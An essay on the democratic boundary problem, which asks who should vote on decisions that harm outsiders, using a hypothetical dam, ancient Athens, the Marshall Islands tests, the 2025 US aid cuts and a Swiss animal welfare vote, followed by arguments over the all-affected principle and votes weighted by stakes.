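# Who Gets a Say: The Boundary Problem and Harm to People Outside a Collective Decision

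## What the boundary problem is

The boundary problem is the question in democratic theory of who should belong to the group that makes a collective decision. Political theorists call that group the demos, from the Greek word for the people. Every democracy needs one, because a majority is always a majority of a particular set of voters, and a different set may produce a different majority.

Suppose a country with 3 million voters holds a referendum on a large dam. Everyone votes, the campaign is honest, and the dam wins by 60 to 40 per cent, or 1.8 million votes to 1.2 million. The river flows on into a second country, where another 2 million voters rely on it for farming and drinking water but have no say in the referendum. If they could vote, 95 per cent would vote no, which makes 1.9 million against and 100,000 for. In a combined vote, 3.1 million people would oppose the dam and 1.9 million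 would support it. The dam wins by 20 points in the first country but would lose by 24 in the combined vote without anyone changing their mind, so the outcome depends on who is included in the electorate.

The upstream referendum is internally fair, meaning that its procedure treats all participants as equals, whatever the result does to outsiders. An outsider is anyone affected by a decision who had no part in making it. The downstream farmers cannot make the usual complaints about elections (fraud, intimidation, a minority kept from the polls), because none of those things happened.

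Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear power station on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius notes that the Swedish people, through their parliament, controlled where the plant was built, the rules for maintaining it and the decision to close it. The Danes had hardly any democratic influence over these decisions, although all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant. Arrhenius concedes that they could lobby the Swedes, but lobbying gave them much less influence than a vote would have.

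### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Putting the boundary itself to a vote doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote. Suppose the upstream country holds a preliminary referendum on whether the people downstream should vote in the main one, and everyone votes with the dam in mind. If only the 3 million upstream voters take part, the 1.8 million who want the dam will keep the people downstream out. If all 5 million take part, the 3.1 million who oppose it will let them in. Either way, the group that votes in the preliminary referendum becomes the electorate for the main one. An earlier vote on who may take part in the preliminary referendum would raise the same problem, as would any vote before that.

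The British lawyer Sir Ivor Jennings summed up this regress in 1956: "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." He was attacking the doctrine of national self-determination, which President Woodrow Wilson had championed during the First World War and which Jennings called ridiculous. The legal scholar Anthony Whelan's *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (1994) tries to defend Wilson against that charge, but its account of the peace settlement illustrates Jennings's worry. In Schleswig, on the border of Germany and Denmark, the inhabitants voted in small units, and officials drew a new frontier that followed the local results. The Czechs, by contrast, received a state as a single people, and it included many border areas with German majorities. Unlike the Germans of Schleswig, who were treated as a people with a choice to make, those in Czechoslovakia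 were treated as a minority from the start. Whelan attributes this difference to where someone had drawn the line.

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that nearly all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected the question of who legitimately makes up the people. The name "boundary problem" comes from a 1983 paper by Frederick Whelan (no connection with Anthony Whelan's article), whose argument Song (2012), *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes and then disputes. Frederick Whelan held that the problem is "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory", because democracy is a method by which a group decides things and so presupposes the group. He concluded that people who present democracy as the only source of legitimate government claim too much for it and should be more careful. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in a collection edited by Bowman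 (2022), *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, picks out a more troubling admission from the same paper, that however impeccable a community's procedures, earlier and undemocratic decisions about its membership in a sense determine the results. This is close to literally true of the dam, because whoever fixed the frontier across the river did more to decide the referendum than the campaign did.

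In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) think that the boundary problem is less bad for democracy than it looks, and that theorists have run three problems together. One is procedural. It arises if a decision is democratic only when its rules, including the rule about who votes, came from an earlier democratic decision, which must meet the same condition. No finite history can satisfy this, so no decision could ever be democratic. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson reject the condition. Suppose a monarch who is about to be forced to abdicate decrees that everyone shall have an equal vote and a fair chance to speak. The people then deliberate and vote unanimously. It would be odd to deny that their decision was democratic merely because a monarch wrote the rules. The condition would also disqualify every existing democracy, since all of them have undemocratic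 decisions somewhere in their past.

That seems right, and it means the upstream referendum was democratic even though nobody ever voted on the border. But it does little to answer the people downstream, whose complaint was never about where the rules came from.

A second problem, which Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson call conceptual, is whether the idea of democracy itself implies anything about who belongs. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought it didn't. He held that a people could define itself however it liked, even by excluding women or religious dissenters, and still be a democracy. Dahl replied, as Song reports, that Britain would then already have been a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Most readers will side with Dahl, but his example concerns people who lived under the government that excluded them, so it doesn't settle whether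 a democracy must include people outside its borders.

Song and several other critics of Frederick Whelan think the reasons democracy is worth having can tell us whom to include. They see democracy as a set of values as well as a set of procedures, and think the values can guide decisions about membership where the procedures can't. Nearly everyone appeals to equality, but Song notices that theorists slide from the moral equality of all human beings to the political equality of the members of one demos. The 2 million people downstream of the dam are hard to leave out if the moral equality of human beings is what matters, but if it is the equality of fellow members, the upstream referendum already honoured it. So the regress is the more tractable part of the boundary problem, and the hard part is a disagreement about what democracy is for.

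### Three things that can change besides the result

Most of the literature treats the boundary problem as a question about the list of voters. The political philosopher David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, thinks that this is too narrow and separates three variables. The constituency is the set of people entitled to take part in the decision. The domain is the territory and the people to whom the decision applies. The scope is the range of issues that the body may decide at all: Oxford City Council, in his example, decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services. (Readers who go back to Dahl should know that he used "domain" for the people who make up the unit, which is Miller's constituency.)

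In Miller's ideal case, constituency, domain and scope line up, and a group decides on matters that are properly its own for an area that it alone inhabits. The dam does not fit this case. The constituency is the 3 million voters upstream. The domain is formally their national territory, but the reservoir will change the river for everyone along its banks. It is an open question whether the flow of a shared river falls within the scope of one country's decisions.

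Changing each variable gives a different solution. Enlarging the constituency means a referendum of 5 million. Changing the domain might mean creating a political unit that covers the whole river basin or, in an extreme case, merging the two countries. Miller thinks a merger is worth considering where neither side can decide anything without serious consequences for the other. Changing the scope leaves both electorates as they are but removes the river from the matters they decide, perhaps by handing it to a joint commission or settling it by treaty. Miller accepts that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even when no electorate controls them directly.

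He also warns that people who favour the first repair, enlarging the constituency, tend to assume that the newcomers will change the outcome in their own favour. Whether they do depends on how many they are and how the other voters react. Suppose that only 500,000 voters lived downstream, with 95 per cent still opposed. The joint referendum would then approve the dam by about 1.83 million to 1.68 million. On these figures, the downstream electorate would need roughly 670,000 voters to change the outcome. With fewer, the farmers would still lose their water, and the upstream government could now say that they had their chance to vote.

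Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, divides the matter differently, into three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it (including what they should take into account), and what the decision should be. When a university fills a post, for example, its members decide, perhaps with some outside experts. They weigh the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, and the right decision is to appoint the best candidate. Valentini points out that even when a university gets the "who" and the "how" right, the person it appoints may turn out to be a disappointment.

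For the dam, the who question is whether 3 million people should vote, or 5 million, or whether some joint body should decide instead. The how question is whether the upstream voters, if the decision is theirs, must find out what the dam will do to the farms below it and give that some weight. The what question is what kind of dam to build, such as one that guarantees a minimum flow all year or one that leaves the riverbed dry every August. The same electorate could choose either.

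Valentini's "who" matches Miller's constituency, but her "what" differs from his scope. Scope determines whether a body may decide an issue, while "what" concerns whether it makes the right decision. A country might be entitled to decide about dams and still build a terrible one. Enlarging the electorate doesn't guarantee the right decision either. The vote of 5 million would stop the dam even if the people upstream had no other source of electricity, and they could then complain, with some justice, that foreigners had left them without any.

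Keeping the questions separate matters because an outsider with a grievance may have a claim on one but not the others. The farmers might have no right to vote but still have a right to a hearing, or to a certain amount of water. Valentini doubts that any general principle answers the who question.

### Four groups of outsiders

The 2 million people downstream are foreigners, the easiest excluded group to describe. They are living, competent adults with opinions about the dam, and they could vote if they were allowed to. Some foreigners who live in the voting country also lack only permission to vote, though the reasons for including them may be stronger.

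If the dam stands for a hundred years, most of the people who live with it, on both sides of the frontier, will be born after the referendum and so cannot vote in it. Arrhenius remarks that they will probably be as competent as present voters, but they "are simply not around". Inviting them to vote would not help, so someone alive now would have to act in their place. In the collection Bowman edited, Arrhenius proposes "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people.

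Animals will never be able to vote, so extending the franchise cannot give them a say. Yet the fish that swim up the river to spawn have a great deal to lose from a wall across it, if fish have interests at all. Arrhenius lists animals, children and future generations as beings whom a proxy could represent. A proxy is a person or office that speaks or votes for someone who cannot.

An AI system, unlike a fish, might be able to cast a vote in the mechanical sense. With AI systems, the dispute is first about whether they have interests that count for their own sake, and whether they can act politically in the sense that voting requires. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, writing in the same collection, conclude that the leading principles of democratic inclusion do not exclude AI systems as such. But an AI would have to meet standards on both points, and they think it uncertain whether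 any ever will.

People can also use AI systems to carry out decisions. An AI system follows a procedure when its behaviour depends on the procedure's result. A developer may run a public input process, meaning a survey, assembly or vote whose results are meant to shape how the system behaves, or the system may take instructions from a lawful authority such as a water ministry. Either way, the system's behaviour depends on someone's choice of whom to include. A developer that surveyed only upstream voters about the dam would find 60 per cent in favour, and one that surveyed both countries in proportion would find 38 per cent. Choosing the sample therefore answers the boundary problem, even if the developer thought of it as a matter of convenience.

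### Five answers

Five views of the matter have serious defenders.

- Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, a principle to which Dahl gave its classic wording in 1970, and one that points towards including the people downstream.
- Everyone whom a body's decisions bind or coerce should have a say in them, so that the farmers' claim depends on whether the upstream state rules them in any real sense.
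- The vote belongs to the citizens of a bounded state, and the dam is for the 3 million to decide.
- Whoever votes, rights should limit what they may do to outsiders, so that some versions of the dam are not open to any majority.
- Outsiders need representatives who can speak for them where the decision happens, and this matters more than giving them ballots.

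## Lawful decisions that gravely harmed outsiders: four cases

In the invented dam example, the referendum is fair in every way except its effect on people downstream. Real decisions that gravely harmed outsiders are seldom so simple. In ancient Athens, in Washington during the Cold War and again in 2025, and in a Swiss referendum in 2022, people with lawful authority made choices whose worst effects fell on others who had no part in them. Some of the procedures were fairer than others to members of the political community. Where a procedure was already unfair to some members, a defender of democracy can blame the harm on that unfairness rather than on the boundary problem.

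### Mytilene and Melos

In 428 BC Mytilene, the leading city on the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens, which led their alliance and ran it as an empire. The city surrendered the next year, and the Athenian assembly, where any adult male citizen could speak and vote, decided its fate. Thucydides tells the story in *History of the Peloponnesian War*. He admitted that he reconstructed the speeches, keeping as close as he could to what the speakers had said.

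Thucydides writes that the Athenians, "in the fury of the moment", first voted to kill every adult man in Mytilene and enslave the women and children. They sent off a ship with the order, but by the next day many of them regretted it. The Mytilenian ambassadors in Athens noticed this and, with Athenian supporters, pressed the authorities to hold a second vote. According to Thucydides, the authorities agreed readily because they could see that most citizens wanted one. By comparison, the Danes across the water from Barsebäck gained little from lobbying.

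In the second debate Cleon, who had carried the first decree, argued for keeping it. His opponent Diodotus denied that he was moved by pity and asked the citizens not to concede "too much either to pity or to indulgence". He argued that a massacre was bad policy, since the common people of the next rebel city would have no reason to surrender it if they expected to die with the ringleaders. Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands, and a second ship reached Lesbos just in time to stop the killing. The Athenians still executed the men their general had picked out as ringleaders. The number in Thucydides' text is a little over a thousand, though some historians suspect a copying error.

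The same assembly, under the same rules and with the same people excluded, chose two very different fates for Mytilene within about a day. This supports Valentini's point that settling who decides does not settle what they will decide. It is harder to tell what changed the voters' minds. Neither speaker asked them to weigh the Mytilenians' interests for their own sake, but the regret that reopened the question seems to have been partly moral, so the citizens may have had moral concerns their speakers thought it unwise to mention.

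Athens did not reconsider its treatment of Melos, a small island that had stayed out of its alliance. In 416 BC an Athenian fleet came to force the island to join. Before the siege, the island's leaders wanted to argue about justice, but the Athenian envoys refused to discuss it. The Melians held out until winter and then surrendered unconditionally. Thucydides reports that the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent 500 colonists to live there. He gives no death toll; *Athens and Melos*, an encyclopedia article, describes the community as small even by Greek standards. Thucydides mentions no debate or vote on the killings, but Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, says that the politician Alcibiades supported the decree, which implies that the assembly passed one.

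The assembly was unusually equal among citizen men, more so than most modern legislatures, since any of them could attend and take part. But women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote, and together they far outnumbered the men who did. Their exclusion is a serious failing on any modern view of democracy, though it doesn't go far towards explaining what happened to Melos, because nothing in Thucydides suggests that those excluded would have been kinder to an enemy city.

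### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

On a Sunday in February 1946, after church, Commodore Ben Wyatt of the US Navy asked the people of Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, to give up their home "for the good of mankind". A film crew recorded the meeting. According to the Arms Control Association, President Harry Truman had approved Bikini as a nuclear test site a month earlier, and the 167 islanders, who knew nothing about radiation and did not expect to leave permanently, had no real choice.

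Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices at Bikini and the neighbouring atoll of Enewetak (Makhijani 2025, *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands*), though some official counts give 66. Their combined force was 108.5 megatons, equal to one Hiroshima bomb every day for 20 years and more than a hundred times the total of all atmospheric tests in Nevada.

The Navy moved the Bikinians to Rongerik, a much smaller atoll, where they went hungry within months. In 1954 a test called Castle Bravo spread so much fallout that the Americans had to evacuate the people of Rongelap as well. Fallout also reached 157 people on Utrik and, in smaller doses, about 13,000 others across the archipelago. Cancer is the best-studied result. The National Cancer Institute gave a Senate committee an early estimate in *Estimation of the Baseline Number of Cancers Among Marshallese*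 (2004), which its researchers later replaced with a lower one. In the later estimate, they attributed about 170 cancers to the fallout among some 25,000 people, who would otherwise have had about 10,600. For the 82 people who received the heaviest doses, they attributed more than half of all expected cancers to the fallout.

About half of the 25,000 were born after testing began, so the later estimate includes harm to people who did not exist when Truman chose the site. The children and grandchildren of Bikini's exiles have also never been able to settle there. The number of people the tests displaced in this sense keeps growing, and no cancer count includes them.

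The *Marshall Islands Chronology* records that after the Castle Bravo test, the islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, if the tests were essential, to make the Americans take every precaution to protect the inhabitants and their possessions. The UN was the proper body to petition because the United States had governed the islands since 1947 under a UN trusteeship and had promised to protect the health of the people there. The United States nevertheless continued testing in 1956 and 1958. It later ran medical and radiological programmes for the people it had exposed.

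American voters did not directly decide on the tests or their site. Truman, who had become president when Franklin Roosevelt died, chose the site as commander-in-chief, and officials planned the tests largely in secret. Voters were linked to these decisions through elections, as is usual in a representative system. They elected Truman in 1948 and Dwight Eisenhower in 1952 and 1956, and both men continued testing. Even that link was flawed, because many Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting in those years. Unlike the farmers below the dam, the Marshallese were ruled by the government that harmed them, though they could not vote for it.

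### American aid, granted in 2003 and cut in 2025

In 2003 the United States created PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which pays for HIV treatment and prevention abroad. President George W. Bush proposed it, and the House passed the founding act by 375 votes to 41. It has since spent over $100 billion. By 2024 it had saved more than 25 million lives, on the usual modelled estimate, and had helped 7.8 million babies to be born without HIV. Hardly any of these people could vote in an American election. PEPFAR is a problem for the view that outsiders do well only when they can vote, because essentially the same electorate and institutions produced both the program and the cuts of 2025.

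Those cuts began as a series of executive acts on which Congress did not vote. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump suspended most foreign aid by executive order. A stop-work order followed on 24 January (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*), and a limited waiver later let some "life-saving" work resume. In March the administration announced that it would cancel 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency.

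Congress did vote in July, on a bill that took back about $8 billion of foreign aid it had already approved. The Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213, after senators had removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR. At the end of August the President withheld nearly $5 billion more, so close to the end of the financial year that the money expired without a vote. The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, calculated that Congress's global health budget lost only about $500 million of $10 billion through formal cancellations. Powers Health (2026) reported that Congress was considering $9.4 billion for global health for 2026, more than double the administration's request but well below the $12.4 billion of the two previous years.

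Courts mostly let the cuts stand. A federal appeals court sided with the administration in August 2025, mainly because it found that the aid groups had no right to bring the case. That left open whether a president may refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated. Americans themselves can complain of such a refusal as a defect in the decision. The defect probably also mattered more to outsiders than the exclusions in Athens did, because a government that carried out Congress's budgets would have cut much less.

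Most of the argument over harm to outsiders came after the freeze, when clinics had already closed. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, told Congress in May 2025 that no children were dying on his watch. Michigan Public's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (2026) contrasts this claim with the case of a boy named Abdullahi, who died of an asthma attack after his clinic stopped receiving free medicine and his parents could not pay for it. House Oversight Democrats cited an estimate of more than 600,000 preventable deaths in a report.

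Rubio also argued that the United States is not responsible for whatever happens abroad when it spends a dollar less. Ending a gift is not the same act as irradiating an atoll, and whether favouring one's own citizens can excuse it is a separate question. Still, 20.6 million people were receiving PEPFAR-supported treatment when the freeze began. They and their governments had planned around that support, and a patient who stops taking the drugs can fall ill and die. A phased withdrawal would have been much easier to defend than a stop-work order that took effect within days.

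### How many people died

The most quoted figure, 14 million deaths by 2030, comes from a 2025 study in The Lancet. The study first compared 133 countries from 2001 to 2021, using a regression that controlled for fixed differences between countries and for factors such as income, sanitation and numbers of doctors. Countries that received the most USAID money per person had 15 per cent lower mortality than those that received little or none, and 32 per cent lower mortality among children under five. Over the whole period, this amounted to nearly 92 million prevented deaths.

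They then simulated the years to 2030 twice, once with funding at its 2023 level and once with an 83 per cent cut in 2025 and no funding from 2026. The second simulation had 14.05 million more deaths, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. Of these additional deaths, 4.5 million were of small children, and 1.8 million occurred in 2025. The range covers uncertainty about the model's estimates, but not the possibility that the cuts would be smaller than the researchers assumed or that other governments would step in, both of which happened.

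Critics disputed the first step. In The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges 'patently absurd' claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, Aaron Brown, who teaches at New York University, objected that the study credits USAID with the entire fall in world mortality over the two decades and with saving another 13 million lives. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because deaths could have risen without AIDS treatment, and the lives saved would then exceed the observed fall. A criticism in the magazine Reason is stronger. The researchers had not committed in advance to particular control variables, which left room to choose ones that gave a striking answer. They did run many alternative models, and they found no link between aid and deaths from injury, which aid should barely affect. They also conceded that their design cannot prove that the aid caused the difference in mortality.

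The Center for Global Development used a simpler method. It divided the fall in American spending by an average cost per life saved, about $3,500 for health aid and $17,800 for humanitarian aid. The result was 500,000 to 1 million deaths in 2025, depending on whether the comparison year was 2023 or 2024. That is roughly a third to a half of the Lancet figure for the same year, and it still does not account for help from others. A later study, *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), covered cuts by all donor countries. It projected 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if existing trends continued and 22.6 million under much deeper cuts.

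All of these are projections. The best actual records concern HIV, and they show less harm than most people feared. PEPFAR supported 20.5 million people on treatment in 2025, only 100,000 fewer than the year before, according to the Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs*. During the year, however, coverage fell by 3.7 million people across 31 countries, 2.9 million of them in South Africa, before recovering almost everywhere by the end of the financial year. Some of this dip may reflect broken reporting. The official release of April 2026 contained only fourth-quarter data, as Honermann and colleagues note, so the dip appears only in data that the government had earlier released by accident. The Center concluded that deaths from the PEPFAR cuts were probably well below the 200,000 a year that its own method had implied.

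*Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* reports models that estimate more than 120,000 deaths from PEPFAR's disruption by November 2025. This is hard to reconcile with UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026), which estimates that AIDS deaths worldwide fell from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025. If the cuts caused 120,000 of the 2025 deaths, the total without the cuts would have fallen by a quarter in one year, when it had been falling by about 30,000 a year. The UNAIDS totals are also estimates, with a range of 440,000 to 740,000 for 2025, so they don't rule out 120,000 deaths from the cuts.

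Prevention fared much worse than treatment. In 62 countries the number of people taking preventive HIV drugs fell by 38 per cent in a year, and PEPFAR tested 67 million people, down from 84 million. People who catch HIV because they lack these services will mostly fall ill years from now, and UNAIDS says it cannot yet measure the full effect. Treatment held up partly because poorer countries paid for more of it themselves. According to The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*, international HIV funding fell by 18 per cent in 2025, but total resources fell by only 6 per cent. In late November 2026 HIV funding in low- and middle-income countries was still $4.3 billion short of what was needed, according to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026).

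Beyond HIV, researchers have measured increases in violence and hunger. *Aiding peace or conflict* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compared African regions by how much aid they had received and found larger spikes of violence where it ended abruptly. Research summarised in *When aid stops overnight*, from the Luxembourg institute LISER, found that by September 2025 an extra 2.7 million people faced acute food shortages, 1.6 million of them at emergency level. Nobody has counted the dead. Many clinics that used to record deaths have closed, an aid expert told CNN. The Center for Global Development calls every figure guesswork until someone collects data on the ground, but it has little doubt that many people have died. Hundreds of thousands of deaths seems a reasonable reading of the evidence so far, and a toll of 14 million by 2030 looks too high unless aid falls much further.

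### The Swiss vote on factory farming

On 25 September 2022 Swiss voters decided whether to write the dignity of farm animals into the constitution and ban factory farming. According to the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative*, the proposal would have required every farm to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the organic farmers' association, on housing, outdoor access, slaughter and group size. The same requirement would have applied to imported animal products. Farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt.

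About 62.9 per cent voted no. Swissinfo puts turnout at 52.3 per cent of 5.5 million eligible citizens, so roughly 1.8 million people voted against and 1.1 million in favour. A constitutional change in Switzerland also needs a majority of the cantons, and PoultryMed's *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming* (2022) reports that only Basel City voted yes.

Of the four decisions, this one came closest to being internally fair. Citizens voted directly on a published text after an open campaign. Foreigners make up about a quarter of Switzerland's population, and the adults among them could not vote, but nobody has suggested that their exclusion decided the result.

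The vote was about the animals' interests. Naoki Peter, a co-president of the campaign group Sentience Politics, recalls in the review *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland* that the main dispute was whether existing welfare law was strict enough. Swiss rules are among the strictest in the world, so a person could honestly believe they were sufficient and vote no. Others probably had the government's objections in mind, which were higher food prices, costly inspections of foreign farms and a breach of trade agreements. So the vote doesn't show that people ignored the animals, but the humans who judged how much the animals' interests required were also the ones who would have to pay for a generous judgment.

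The harm is harder to state here than in the other cases. The vote kept the existing rules, so the animals affected are those that would have lived better under the new ones. Switzerland slaughters tens of millions of chickens a year, and most would have gained some space or time outdoors, but only after a transition that could have lasted until 2047. Not everyone accepts that a chicken can be wronged. If it can, this vote failed far more outsiders than the Athenian assembly ever did, even though its procedure had very few flaws.

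### What four chosen cases can establish

These cases were picked because outsiders were badly harmed, with PEPFAR added as a counterweight. They show that lawful decisions, including some made by fair votes, can gravely harm people and animals who had no part in them, but not how often this happens. Adding similar cases, such as deportations or refusals of asylum, wouldn't make the list more representative. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of decisions drawn without looking at their results, including the many treaties, tariffs and budgets that were forgotten because they did outsiders little harm or some good. The four cases also don't show what the excluded would have achieved with a vote. In Mytilene, a few ambassadors and a change of mood were enough to reverse the first decision, while the 167 people of Bikini could have voted in every American election from 1946 onwards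 without changing a result.

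## The view that everyone affected should have a say

The 167 people of Bikini had more at stake in the American nuclear tests than almost any American did, but they had no part in choosing the site. Many people would call their exclusion a wrong in itself, in addition to the exile and the fallout. The all-affected principle generalizes this reaction, holding that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

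An early ancestor of this view is a maxim in the sixth-century law code of the emperor Justinian, that what touches all alike must have the approval of all. It was a rule of private law, for matters such as several guardians sharing the care of one child. In *The All-Affected Principle*, the opening chapter of a 2024 collection, the political theorists Archon Fung and Sean Gray note that many people credit the modern version to Dahl. He wrote in 1970 that all the people affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government".

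Dahl thought that giving everyone affected a say was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had awkward results. A city's school decisions may matter a great deal to someone barely affected by its zoning decisions, so the electorate might have to change from one issue to the next. People who pay more tax might demand more votes. A Latin American friend of Dahl's had remarked, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because of what American politics did to his country.

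### Why being affected might matter

One argument for the principle is that having a say helps people protect their interests. Most people know their own interests better than others do, and politicians have little reason to look after people who cannot vote for or against them. If the people of Copenhagen had voted on the Barsebäck plant, Swedish politicians would have had to care what they thought of the risk.

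The other ground is personal autonomy, or self-rule. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Kim Angell and Robert Huseby (2020) say that each person should be the author of their own life. Nobody can be the sole author of a decision that only a group can make, but each person can at least be a co-author of the collective decisions that shape their life.

These grounds support different remedies. If the point is to protect interests, someone else can sometimes do the protecting. Robert Goodin, the boldest defender of the principle, stresses in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that it is affected interests that need enfranchising, and not always the affected people in person, so a guardian or a legal limit on the majority may have to stand in for those who cannot vote. Autonomy is harder to delegate. A kind upstream government could guarantee the farmers below the dam all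 the water they need, and they would still depend on its kindness. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, accordingly thinks that the principle covers only people who can act politically. Appointing someone to speak for future generations may lead to better decisions, on his view, but it doesn't give those generations a share in making them. (Whether people who will exist only if a policy goes ahead have interests in it at all is a separate puzzle.)

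Neither ground makes every interest count. Arrhenius, who has defended the principle since 2005 and answered its critics again in 2018, gives a man no power over what his neighbour reads, even if the neighbour's books make him sincerely miserable. Angell and Huseby leave out interests in harming others. The political theorist Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, goes further and counts only effects on a person's chances of self-development and self-determination. Effects on food, shelter, education and security qualify, but missing a new film because the cinema was full does not.

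### Affected by which options?

To apply the principle, somebody has to work out whom a decision affects before anyone votes on it. On the most natural reading, these are the people whose situation the chosen option actually changes. Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that this reading is incoherent, and the dam on the shared river shows why.

Suppose a vote that excludes the farmers downstream approves a dam that would take their water. The decision affects them, so they should have had a vote. But if they vote, the dam is defeated and they keep their water, so the decision does not affect them and they had no claim to a vote. Whether or not the farmers are included, the result implies that the wrong people voted.

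The obvious repair is to compare the options with each other instead of comparing the result with the present. Arrhenius counts a person as affected if the possible outcomes differ in value for that person. In his version of a case Miller raised as an objection, one policy gives group X a gain of 10 and costs group Y 10, while the other gives X a gain of 5 and leaves Y as it is. The two outcomes differ by 10 for Y whichever policy wins, so Y belongs in the electorate from the start, and so do the farmers. David Owen's *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) also defends a version of the actual reading against Goodin, then considers how to specify the set of options.

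The difficulty reappears with that question, because whoever writes the ballot can exclude people by leaving out the option they care about. Suppose the upstream government asks its voters only whether to put the dam in the north valley or the south valley, and not whether to build it. Both sites would leave the farms equally dry, so the farmers have no stake in the choice between them. By Arrhenius's test they therefore get no vote, although the dam will ruin them.

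Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any option could affect, including options that nobody has put on the agenda. This avoids the circularity, because who could be affected doesn't depend on who wins or who drafted the question. But it includes nearly everyone. Lagerspetz explains that a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, so everyone it might have helped has an interest in how it is spent. When Congress founded PEPFAR in 2003, it could have used the same money for malaria or tax cuts, and each alternative would have given different people a claim to a say. Goodin accepted this conclusion, writing that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...".

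Arrhenius thinks this goes too far and would include only people with a stake in the choice actually being made. He also says that a full account of influence must cover influence over the agenda. But we must then decide who has a claim to shape the agenda, which is very close to the question the principle was meant to answer.

Probable affectedness lies between the two. It includes the people whom the likely options would affect and excludes those whom only a far-fetched option would affect. Most upstream voters want the dam, so the farmers will probably lose their water and should vote. But once they join the electorate, the dam will probably fail and they will probably keep their water, so they no longer qualify. Some circularity therefore remains, because the likelihood of each option depends on who votes.

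Goodin's preferred wording in 2011 avoids this by applying the probability to the effects of options, not to the options themselves. He would include everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The dam then counts if it would probably hurt the farmers, even if it is doing badly in the polls. But since every possible agenda still counts, almost everyone must be included, and Goodin again ends up with one worldwide electorate.

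Any use of probability also requires someone to estimate it. No serious accident ever happened at Barsebäck, so judged by actual results alone, the plant did the Danes little harm. Suppose engineers had put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.3 per cent over 30 years. A rule that counted only risks above 1 per cent would have excluded Copenhagen, while a threshold of 0.1 per cent would have included it. Arrhenius suggests avoiding a threshold by scaling each person's influence to the probability that they have something at stake. Most people would then have little or no influence over most decisions, which seems right. Their influence would still depend heavily on whose engineers made the estimates.

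### Votes in proportion to stakes

Goodin doesn't mind giving a vote to people who aren't affected. He argues that those with nothing at stake will vote at random, so their votes will cancel out and the people who care will decide the outcome. Lagerspetz considers a case with 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected ones, about 500,000 of whom would vote each way if they voted at random. He objects that real voters have old prejudices and opinions about how other people should live, so they could outvote a small group.

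Goodin's argument also has an arithmetical problem. A million coin tosses almost never split evenly, and the average gap between heads and tails is about 800. If the affected group divides 600 to 400, a million random votes will overturn its choice about 42 per cent of the time. Even a unanimous group of 1,000 would lose roughly one time in six.

It seems better to give people more say where they have more at stake. Under Angell and Huseby's scheme, a person's voting weight on a decision is their share of the voters' total stakes in it. In their example, A, B and C vote on three proposals. Each has an immense stake in passing a different proposal, and the other two have a slight interest in stopping it. Proposal X might be a wheelchair ramp that A needs to leave the building, while B and C would rather not pay for it. The table puts the large stakes at 10 and the small ones at 1.

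| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes (10) | no (1) | no (1) |
| B | no (1) | yes (10) | no (1) |
| C | no (1) | no (1) | yes (10) |
| Equal votes | fails, 1 to 2 | fails, 1 to 2 | fails, 1 to 2 |
| Weighted votes | passes, 10 to 2 | passes, 10 to 2 | passes, 10 to 2 |

With equal votes, everyone loses on the issue they care about most. If votes are weighted, A has 83 per cent of the power over X and about 8 per cent over each of the other issues, and each person wins on the issue that matters most to them but loses on two that matter less. Three neighbours could reach the same result by trading votes, but millions of strangers mostly cannot.

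Weighting votes by stake would also help the farmers in the version of the dam case where only 500,000 voters live downstream, too few to stop the dam with equal votes. If each downstream voter has twice as much at stake as each upstream voter, the weighted count is 1.85 million for the dam and 2.15 million against. The dam is defeated whenever a downstream stake is more than a third larger than an upstream one.

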